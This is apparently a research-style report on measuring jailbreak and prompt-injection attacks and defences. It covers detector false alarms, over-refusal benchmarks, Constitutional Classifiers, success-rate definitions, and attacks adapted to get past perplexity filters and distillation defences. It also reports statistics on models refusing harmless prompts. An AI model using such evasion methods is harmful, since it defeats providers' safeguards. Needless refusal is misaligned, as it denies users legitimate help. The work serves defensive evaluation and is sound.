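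An error this large would make a session-blocking rule unusable. If a filter flags 5% of harmless prompts, independently of one another, a rule that locks users out after three flags will block 7.5% of users who send 20 harmless prompts. At 23.6%, MTK's actual rate on the first set of real prompts with Llama 2, the rule will block 88% of them.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced detection. On Llama 2, the average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector that uses the model's internals averaged more than 41.6% detection on any of the four models.

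Papers on such detectors usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK's average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.935, but at the 1% budget it detected only 12.5% of attacks. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many users. Detection can also change sharply over a narrow range of thresholds. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, which adds a string of characters to the request, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

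Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses may help it catch that attack, but can also make it worse at catching others. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious examples with ones resembling the character-string attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the character-string attack, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

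Even a filter that stays within its limit on false alarms will mostly flag harmless prompts if attacks are rare. Suppose ten prompts in every 10,000 are attacks. A filter with a 5% false-alarm rate and 57% detection flags about 500 harmless prompts and six attacks. A provider can tolerate this if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, better check, but not if every flag produces a refusal.

### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

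Users with legitimate questions on sensitive topics are so few that averages over all traffic barely reflect how a defense affects them. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark tests such questions directly. It pairs each harmful prompt, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism or fraud, with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one prompt may ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the other for a history of that crime. The public set has 500 pairs.

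The Average Risk Score is the average share of harmful elements in a model's replies to the harmful prompts, according to a majority of three judge models. The Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. The models below all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
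| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are at opposite ends of the trade-off between risk and over-refusal. From Scale AI's full ranking of these older models, a buyer who could accept 2% over-refusal would choose Claude 4 Opus, and one who could accept 6% would choose Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Haiku is worse than Claude 4 Sonnet on both measures, with higher risk and more refusals of harmless prompts. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is secure.

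Pairing makes the two scores easier to interpret, since a model can't do well on both by reacting only to a prompt's subject. But the harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so an over-refusal score of 21 doesn't mean that the model refuses a fifth of ordinary users' requests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) keeps the paired design for 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, which lets an evaluator check whether changing the language affects one score more than the other.

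The trade-off persists in newer models. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A single over-refusal score can therefore hide the fact that a service works much worse for a historian of racism than for a criminal lawyer.

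Adding a defence to a model can have unpredictable effects on users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences across models and counts partial refusals as well as full ones. Some defences that insert safety reminders into the prompt caused many refusals with one model and few with another. Another defence, Self-Defend, fully refused more than half of the safe but ambiguous prompts when it guarded a Gemma model. A provider therefore has to measure utility on the complete system rather than rely on a figure that a defence's developers obtained with a different model.

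### What Constitutional Classifiers cost users

Anthropic has published measurements of the extra refusals and computation caused by filters that it tested on its own traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained these filters, one for inputs and one for outputs, on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output filter scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so users can start reading before the whole reply has been checked.

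The researchers built two main versions. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But this version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a practical product.

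For the second version, which covered only chemical weapons, they set thresholds with a constrained objective. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on real multi-turn conversations;
- a rate of at most 5% on real single-turn prompts;
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

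On automated tests, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused 19 more of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. In its post *constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic describes this increase as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists. Running the model with this version also took 23.7% more compute.

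In this paper, the best evidence of security and the best evidence of utility come from different systems. The human attackers faced the version that refused 44% of traffic, and the paper reports only automated tests of the version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original, broader subject matter, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Sampled attacks from the earlier exercise succeeded less often against this system than against the first version, but the attackers had not designed those prompts for it.

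The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring both on the same system. It replaces the two filters with one that reads each reply together with the message that prompted it, since a reply in coded language may look harmless on its own. To reduce computation, the final system checks traffic in two stages. A detector inside the model, which needs very little computation, screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user.

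The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
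| Single filter for message and reply | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% and that compute fell 40-fold. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction in refusals is about a third. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the compute-intensive single filter. Relative to the previous generation, it is about 29-fold, which is still large. Anthropic reports in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that the new system adds about 1% to compute.

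The final system isn't the best on every measure. A provider with a 0.04% limit on refusals would have to use the two-stage version, which needs about eight times as much compute. The final system's security advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it is based on testers finding one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

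The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, during which the final system scored conversations without acting on them. It counts everything the system would have refused, including any genuine attacks, so the share of harmless requests refused can't be much higher and may be lower. At a million requests a day, it means 500 refusals a day. An overall rate doesn't show whether those refusals fall on 500 different people or repeatedly on a few toxicologists, which matters a great deal to the users affected.

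## Choosing which success rate to report

Suppose a player sends the secret-word assistant 20 messages in one session, and only the last one gets the word. The attack success rate is 5% if we count messages and 100% if we count sessions. Papers and company reports use the same name for both figures, and for at least two others.

### Four rates

In the earlier example of the provider with a hundred assistants, each assistant's secret word is a separate goal g, and p_g is the probability that a single attempt at g produces a violation. The table gives each rate as a probability for a goal drawn at random.

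| Rate | Probability | Meaning for the hundred assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | P(V_1 = 1) = E[p_g] | Share that reveal their word in reply to a single message |
| Best of K | P(V_t = 1 for some t ≤ K) | Share that reveal it at least once in K separate attempts |
| Session | P(V(h) = 1), where h is the transcript of a whole session | Share that reveal it at any point in a conversation |
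| Universal | P(V(S(τ(g)), g) = 1), with the prompt template τ fixed before g is drawn | Share that reveal it when all receive the same message |

All four rates are violation probabilities, but they assume attackers with different powers. Under the one-attempt rate, an attacker may write a different message for each assistant, while the universal rate requires one message for all of them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write the one-attempt and best-of-K rates as ASR@1 and ASR@N, which at least shows the number of attempts.

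Chouldechova and colleagues note that the term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, whereas most papers report a share of goals. Some organisations do count attacks. When Anthropic tested its browser agent, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the success rate as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. A reader who sees "100 attempts" could easily mistake the result for a best-of-100 rate.

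The same data can yield very different success rates. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports a 100% attack success rate for a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, but also one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% presumably means that every agent failed at least once.

Converting the share of attacks that succeed into the share of sessions with at least one success requires more data. Conley and Chang's multi-turn rates are shares of attacks, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 16.2%. If every conversation contained the same number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could be as low as 16%, if every attack in those conversations succeeded, or as high as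 78%, if no conversation had more than one success.

### Repeated attempts at one goal

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 98%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success.

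The formula assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns from refusals may raise it, and a provider that suspends the account reduces it to zero. If p_t is the probability that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_K)

This version holds for any attacker, but an evaluator can't work out the later terms from a test that stopped after one attempt.

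### Two systems with the same average

The formula also applies to only one goal at a time. Suppose an attempt against system A succeeds with probability 0.10 on every goal, while an attempt against system B always succeeds on 10% of goals and never on the rest. Both systems have a one-attempt success rate of 10%.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
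| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

A and B are the two extremes. If repeated attempts at a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, any system with a one-attempt rate of 10% has a best-of-50 rate between 10% and 99.5%. Putting the average one-attempt rate into the formula gives the upper end of this range, because the formula's curve flattens as p rises. Extra attempts add little on goals that are already easy, so differences in difficulty between goals always lower the best-of-50 rate.

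The two systems also need different defences. Limiting attackers to five attempts cuts the risk on system A from 99.5% to 41% but doesn't reduce it on system B, whose provider has to find and fix the system's weaknesses on specific goals.

Real systems tend to fall between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula, applied to the average of 4.7%, predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The prediction is fairly close at ten but far too high at a hundred, as expected if some targets were much harder than others.

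Feng and colleagues model this unevenness directly. They assume that the probabilities p_g follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For large N, the best-of-N rate is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α come from the fitted curve. A small α means that many goals have a success probability close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of goals that hold out. Using 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

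The ranking of two attacks with different values of α can reverse as the attempt budget grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack based on random changes to the prompt had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at one attempt but a higher rate at 15. If a paper reports the success rate at only one budget, the choice of budget partly determines which attack appears better.

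The extrapolation formula implies that attacks on every goal eventually succeed, which is false for system B. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some goals were achieved on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many never in 100 attempts, so it added a separate group of goals with a success probability of exactly zero. But 100 failures can't distinguish a probability of zero from one of 0.0001, because 100 attempts at 0.0001 would also all fail 99% of the time. The difference matters for claims of safety because, at 0.0001, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

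### One prompt for every goal

An attacker with several prompt templates can be scored in two ways. An evaluator can find the single template that works on the most goals, or count every goal on which at least one template works. The first figure can never exceed the second:

max_τ P(τ works on g) ≤ P(at least one τ works on g)

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an automated attack with three templates. On the small open model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. To reach 88%, an attacker may have to run the attack up to three times per request, once with each template. The 69% rate is the relevant one for someone who wants a prompt to post online for others to use.

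Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" for both figures. Their paper also separates rates measured on the goals that the attacker used to choose the template from rates measured on new goals. Using the same goals to choose and test a template inflates its rate, because the template may have been chosen partly by luck. If 50 templates each have a true universal rate of 20% and are all tried on the same 50 goals, the best one will score about a third. On new goals, it will fall back to about 20%. A threshold for universality, such as the 75% that Timm and colleagues use, should therefore be tested on goals that were not used in the search.

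### The best of 392 samples against one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

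The 89% came from 49 sampling settings with eight replies each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge then decided whether it was a success. For the rival attack, the researchers ran 500 steps of search and generated one reply with the final string. They therefore compared something close to a best-of-392 rate with a one-attempt rate. By the formula above, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would count as a success for the first method 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been a closer match to test 392 of the 500 strings from the search and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

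They then ran their own experiment to test whether the sampling settings mattered, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 across most settings and moved only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

The reason is the same unevenness that separates systems A and B. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives the same kind of reply to a given request. Suppose it always answers one of five requests and never answers the other four. The one-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 20%. Now suppose a higher temperature lowers the first request's probability to 0.80 and raises the others to 0.05. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is now about 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this pattern in the model's replies. The probability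 fell for many requests, while it rose slightly above zero for others. The smaller 7B chat model followed the pattern less closely, and its one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repetition alone can raise the rate this much, an attack that uses 50 attempts should be compared with 50 plain requests. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts but giving the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. In Chu and colleagues' study, the strongest jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

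The 0.83 and the 0.88 came from different judges, so they don't show that the best attack was useless. Many of the requests were also harmless, which makes it easier to get an answer by asking again. The result still shifts the burden of proof, because the original study can't show how much of the 0.88 came from the jailbreak rather than the 50 attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise on the same model at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent each of 50 requests from another benchmark 100 times in its original wording. With one reply per request, none of three judging methods found any successes. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model with written scoring instructions. The researchers estimated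 about 42% from an informal reading. Some replies that passed the phrase check were incoherent.

When scored by the language-model judge, plain repetition had a higher success rate than all eight jailbreaks that Nguyen and colleagues tested on this model, the best of which reached 30%. But each jailbreak had at most 25 replies, so this comparison unfairly favors repetition. The judge had also not been validated for these tests.

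These experiments are evidence about measuring attack success. They used Llama 2, which is three years old, so the results don't indicate how a model released in 2026 would respond to repeated requests.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison is fair if it meets two conditions. The first is that the underlying quantities must be comparable. A drug trial that compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Comparing a success rate based on the best of 392 attempts with one based on a single attempt fails it for the same reason.

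The other condition is valid measurement, which means that each reported rate is a sound estimate of the quantity it is supposed to represent. Unrepresentative test requests and judges whose errors differ between systems both violate this condition, so two reports can use the same K and still not be comparable.

Their argument covers only tests that produce rates for comparison. Much red teaming aims instead to find failures nobody knew about. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal its secret word by asking for a poem, a single transcript proves the attack can work, and the provider can start fixing the problem without knowing whether the attack succeeds one time in ten or one in a thousand. But the transcript can't show that this assistant is less secure than another.

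### A tracker that states its K

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker gives the number of attempts alongside its main security results. For indirect prompt injection, it reports the chance that a model is compromised within 15 attacks. iAfrica lists the lowest rates as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the highest as 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

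These figures are for prompt injection, not jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, the tracker reports the chance of a break within one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark. This rate isn't directly comparable with Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, because the two differ in both the kind of attack and the value of K.

K also needs a unit. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 are different attacks rather than 15 repeats of one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses N for the number of altered versions of a prompt and M for the number of replies sampled from each. Fifteen versions sampled once each and one version sampled 15 times both use 15 inputs, but the second test measures only the system's randomness.

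Gray Swan's page also shows that the success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per attacker. In one public competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded. If every attempt had carried the same 2.8% chance, practically everyone who made that many attempts would have succeeded, so the chance of success evidently varies as much among attackers as it does among goals.

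Stating K prevents some bad comparisons between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which attackers given 15 attempts compromised Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% per attack for Sol, from OpenAI's indirect tests. Comparing that 3.77% with Opus 5's 2.0% would make the two models look fairly close, but on Anthropic's test attackers succeeded ten times as often against Sol. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but both of its figures use the same K.

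### What to publish

A report should first state K, including how many distinct inputs it covers and how many samples of each. Reporting success at a single value of K is rarely enough. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve of success against the number of attempts, which lets a provider read off the rate at its own message limit.

Many tests stop working on a goal after the first success. This saves money and leaves the best-of-K rate unchanged, but it distorts any rate per attempt. With system B and a limit of 50 attempts, ten typical goals would produce one success on the first attempt and 450 failures on the other nine goals. Dividing successes by attempts gives 0.2%, although the true one-attempt rate is 10%. If a judge decides when to stop, a single false positive also ends the attack before it can succeed.

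Results for each goal are more useful than any average. If an evaluator makes n attempts at a goal without stopping early, and c of them succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a goal with two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 19%. Averaging this over all goals gives the best-of-k rate for any k up to n, so a reader can compare the results with a paper that used a different budget. It also reveals whether the system is more like A or B.

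Confidence intervals should treat goals, rather than attempts, as the sample. Suppose an evaluator tests system B on 50 goals with 100 attempts each, and the attack succeeds on every attempt for five goals and on none for the rest. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 11%. With the 50 goals as the sample, the correct interval is about 4% to 21%. A success rate of zero needs an interval too. The bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, gives 0% to 0% when there were no successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% for a result of zero, which corresponds to 100 trials without a success.

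The report should include a resampling baseline, in which the evaluator sends the plain requests K times with the same settings and judge. If an attack reaches a 60% success rate in 50 attempts and the plain requests reach 55% in the same number, the attack adds five percentage points. For the secret-word assistant, the baseline is to ask for the word outright 20 times.

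## Comparing attacks under the same limits

To rank attacks, an evaluator has to run them all under the same limits, and each attack has to be designed for those limits. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tried this with five automated attacks in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their attacker sends one message to a model with a safety-focused system prompt, and can't remove that prompt, change the chat format or prefill the reply. The researchers compare the attacks by how unlikely the message is as ordinary text and how much computation it took to find.

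### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

Some automated attacks add strings of gibberish to a request, while others rewrite it in fluent English. Providers can block gibberish with a filter that rejects improbable text, so an attack that works only as gibberish is of little use against a system with such a filter. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends one for production use.

The usual measure of improbability is perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicted each token, on average, only as well as a uniform guess among 100 tokens would.

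An N-gram model predicts by counting short sequences. With N = 2, it looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams. If "the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "river" follows it 10 times, the probability of "river" after "the" is 0.01. In general,

P(w_n | w_{n−1}) = C(w_{n−1}, w_n) / C(w_{n−1})

where C is the number of times a token or pair occurs. Boreiko and colleagues add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection is very unlikely rather than impossible. They then take a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, and calculate

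PPL = [1/P(w_2 | w_1) × … × 1/P(w_8 | w_7)]^(1/7)

Suppose six of the seven pairs are as common as "the river" and each contributes a factor of 100, while the seventh never occurs in the collection and contributes a factor of a billion. The perplexity is then (10^12 × 10^9)^(1/7) = 1,000. If two of the seven pairs are unseen, it is 10,000, and if three are, it is 100,000. The limit is 38,276, so this window would pass with two unseen pairs and fail with three. A prompt must stay below the limit in every window.

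The filter's counts of token pairs come from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and Reddit posts. Earlier filters calculated perplexity with a neural language model, often the model under attack. Each target then has its own limit, so attacks on different models don't face the same test. A neural model is also slower, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A table of counts is the same for every target, needs no graphics processor, and shows which pair of tokens raised the score. Longer sequences worked less well than pairs, because many sequences in ordinary text are missing even from a very large collection.

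To avoid blocking ordinary users, Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text not used in the counts fell below it. They then tested it on 27,630 prompts from a public set of instructions for assistants, and 99.9% of those also passed.

Those prompts were short, about 30 tokens on average. The filter is more likely to reject a long document, because one failing window is enough. If separate windows failed independently 0.1% of the time, the filter would reject at least 12% of 1,000-token documents. The user's language matters even more. When the researchers translated 300 test requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions, 69% of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese ones. A provider with Finnish customers couldn't use this limit without changing it.

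### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The standard estimate for running a language model is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens include those the model reads and those it writes. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. Attacks that compute gradients, which show how the output would change with each input token, need about twice as much again for that step. The total includes any helper models or judges that the attack uses, and it doesn't depend on how fast the attacker's computer is.

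The researchers set no single cap on computation. They plot attack success against computation used, so readers can choose a cap, but the attacks have different stopping rules and some curves end earlier than others.

The cap can determine which of two defences looks better. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, the strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter. Once adapted, it succeeded 62% of the time against either the bigram filter or a filter based on the model's own perplexity. But the median computation rose by about half with the first filter and almost sevenfold with the second. Under a cap of 10^17 operations, at least half the attacks on the first filter would have finished, while more than half of those on the second would have reached the cap before finishing.

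Boreiko and colleagues argue that the second filter gives a false sense of security because it only increases the computation needed to find successful prompts. This is slightly inconsistent with their own threat model, which treats the computation an attack needs as a layer of defence. The extra computation does protect the model until somebody finds a more efficient attack, but nobody can tell from the success rate how soon that will happen.

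### Five attacks before and after adapting

The main experiment used 300 harmful requests and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Gemma families. Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, search for token strings, readable or not, that make the model comply. The other three, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, use a language model to produce more fluent text. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

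| Attack | Text it produces | No perplexity limit | Limit applied, attack unchanged | Limit applied, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Often unreadable | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Often unreadable | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Fluent | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The 1% for GCG is the mean of its results on the individual models. The paper prints an average of 9%, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point.)

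An evaluator who applied the filter and reused the old attacks unchanged would have ranked AutoDAN first and PRS last. After the researchers redesigned each attack to satisfy the limit, PRS was first again by a wide margin. On Llama 2 7B, adapting the prompts lowered their median bigram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, slightly below the limit.

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on searching for strings beat fluent ones even under a limit that ought to favour fluency. The evidence is strong for PRS, whose adapted version did best on all ten models. It is weaker for GCG, because adapted AutoDAN had a higher success rate on four of the ten. GCG also leads AutoDAN by only five points, while it trails PRS by 58. PRS starts from text that people prepared in advance, and some of its lead may come from that text rather than from the search. The researchers acknowledge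 that their computation count leaves out the work of preparing it. By the same count, an attacker who copies a working jailbreak from a website uses no computation.

The judge's errors make the lowest success rates in the table somewhat uncertain. On 2,000 responses labelled by two of the researchers, it wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones and missed 18% of the violations. PAIR's success rates on most of the Llama models were 2% to 4%, so they could consist largely of false alarms.

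Under the same limits, adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 80% against Llama 3 8B and 96% against Llama 3.1 8B, so the oldest model was the hardest to jailbreak. But all the models ran with a system prompt written for Llama 2, which may have suited that model better than its successors.

### Unusual text and harmful text

A perplexity limit has a weakness as a safety measure because it can block unusual but harmless text and allow harmful requests written in ordinary English. PAIR remained almost as effective when the researchers applied the filter. Unlike the pixel limit for image classifiers, the perplexity limit is unrelated to the test for a violation.

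Boreiko and colleagues justify their filter by arguing that attackers already have to get past perplexity filters, and that the fluent attacks were much weaker than PRS to begin with. They don't claim that the filter recognises harm. Their argument is fair for the five attacks they tested, but it doesn't cover people who write jailbreaks by hand, who according to Rando and colleagues still find better attacks than automated methods do. The limit represents a real obstacle where a provider runs a perplexity filter, but on other systems it is only a restriction shared by all the attacks, and their ranking may not carry over.

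The ranking also depends on measuring effort by computation rather than by number of inputs. PAIR sent the target at most about 60 inputs per request. Adapted PRS needed a median of about 5 × 10^16 operations on Llama 2 7B, enough to process about 3,700 inputs of 1,000 tokens each. PRS also needs token probabilities, so an outsider who has only 20 messages and can't see the probabilities can't run it against a hosted assistant. They could, however, search on an open model and send the resulting prompt to the target. Boreiko and colleagues tried this on six larger models, three of them from OpenAI, and the prompts kept a high success rate on most of the six.

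### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict on a defence

These choices affect judgements of defences as much as they affect rankings of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed this in October 2025 by adapting attacks to published defences.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker in smaller steps in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, which is about copying a model rather than jailbreaking it. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a large model, the teacher. The defence they studied, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that its answers are less useful for training but still mostly correct. At one setting, it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

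That evaluation assumed an attacker who sent each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trained on the unmodified replies. Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the interface's features, and they changed these assumptions one at a time.

In the first test, the attacker kept to the original limits and only deleted repeated passages from the replies before training, which uses no queries. The student recovered much of its lost accuracy. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings tested. Letting the attacker supply the first word of each reply then added about five percentage points at every query limit, and with enough queries the defence had almost no effect at any of the five settings.

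A provider whose API allows prefilling would have been wrong to rely on the defence, even though it appeared effective in the original evaluation. The experiments cover one defence, one small teacher model and one set of questions. The attacker could also identify wrong answers and ask again, which is easy in school mathematics and much harder for open-ended requests.

The study also suggests how to choose a query budget. Because the defence makes some answers wrong, ordinary users have to ask again too. If they need 1.5 tries per question on average, the test should allow an attacker at least 1.5 queries per question, since the provider can't enforce a lower limit without cutting off ordinary users. For the secret-word assistant, if ordinary users often send 40 messages a day, a test that stops after 20 misses attackers who send no more messages than ordinary users do.

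### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 seem to contradict each other. As of the week of 13 July, Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak in any of their five domains, which included cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its tests, often within hours.

The second result comes from OpenAI's system card, the safety document for the GPT-5.6 models. AISI's blog lists no AISI report on these tests. Few details are available, but the finding is probably reliable because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own product.

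| | FAR.AI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Fixed attacks, written without reference to the target's replies | Specialists working over several rounds |
| Access | Model inputs, including the system prompt and invented earlier turns | Also the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and live filter verdicts |
| Domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Cyber, for the jailbreaks reported |
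| Effort | 1,500 combinations of known techniques | Often hours per jailbreak |
| Universal means | Success on more than 75% of requests in a domain | Threshold not stated |
| System tested | Version available in mid-July | Successive versions up to launch |

Both verdicts can be true. FAR.AI's result means that an unsophisticated attacker using common techniques would probably fail, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by its method at $14,000 or more. AISI's result shows that the system was far from secure against skilled attackers who could see the monitor's reasoning. It doesn't show that an outsider could have found the same jailbreaks, because real users never see that reasoning. Still, special access may matter only for finding a jailbreak. Anyone who obtains one that works on the public product can use it.

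OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time of launch. FAR.AI probably tested the system with those fixes in place, so some of the difference in results may come from testing different versions. AISI nevertheless expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

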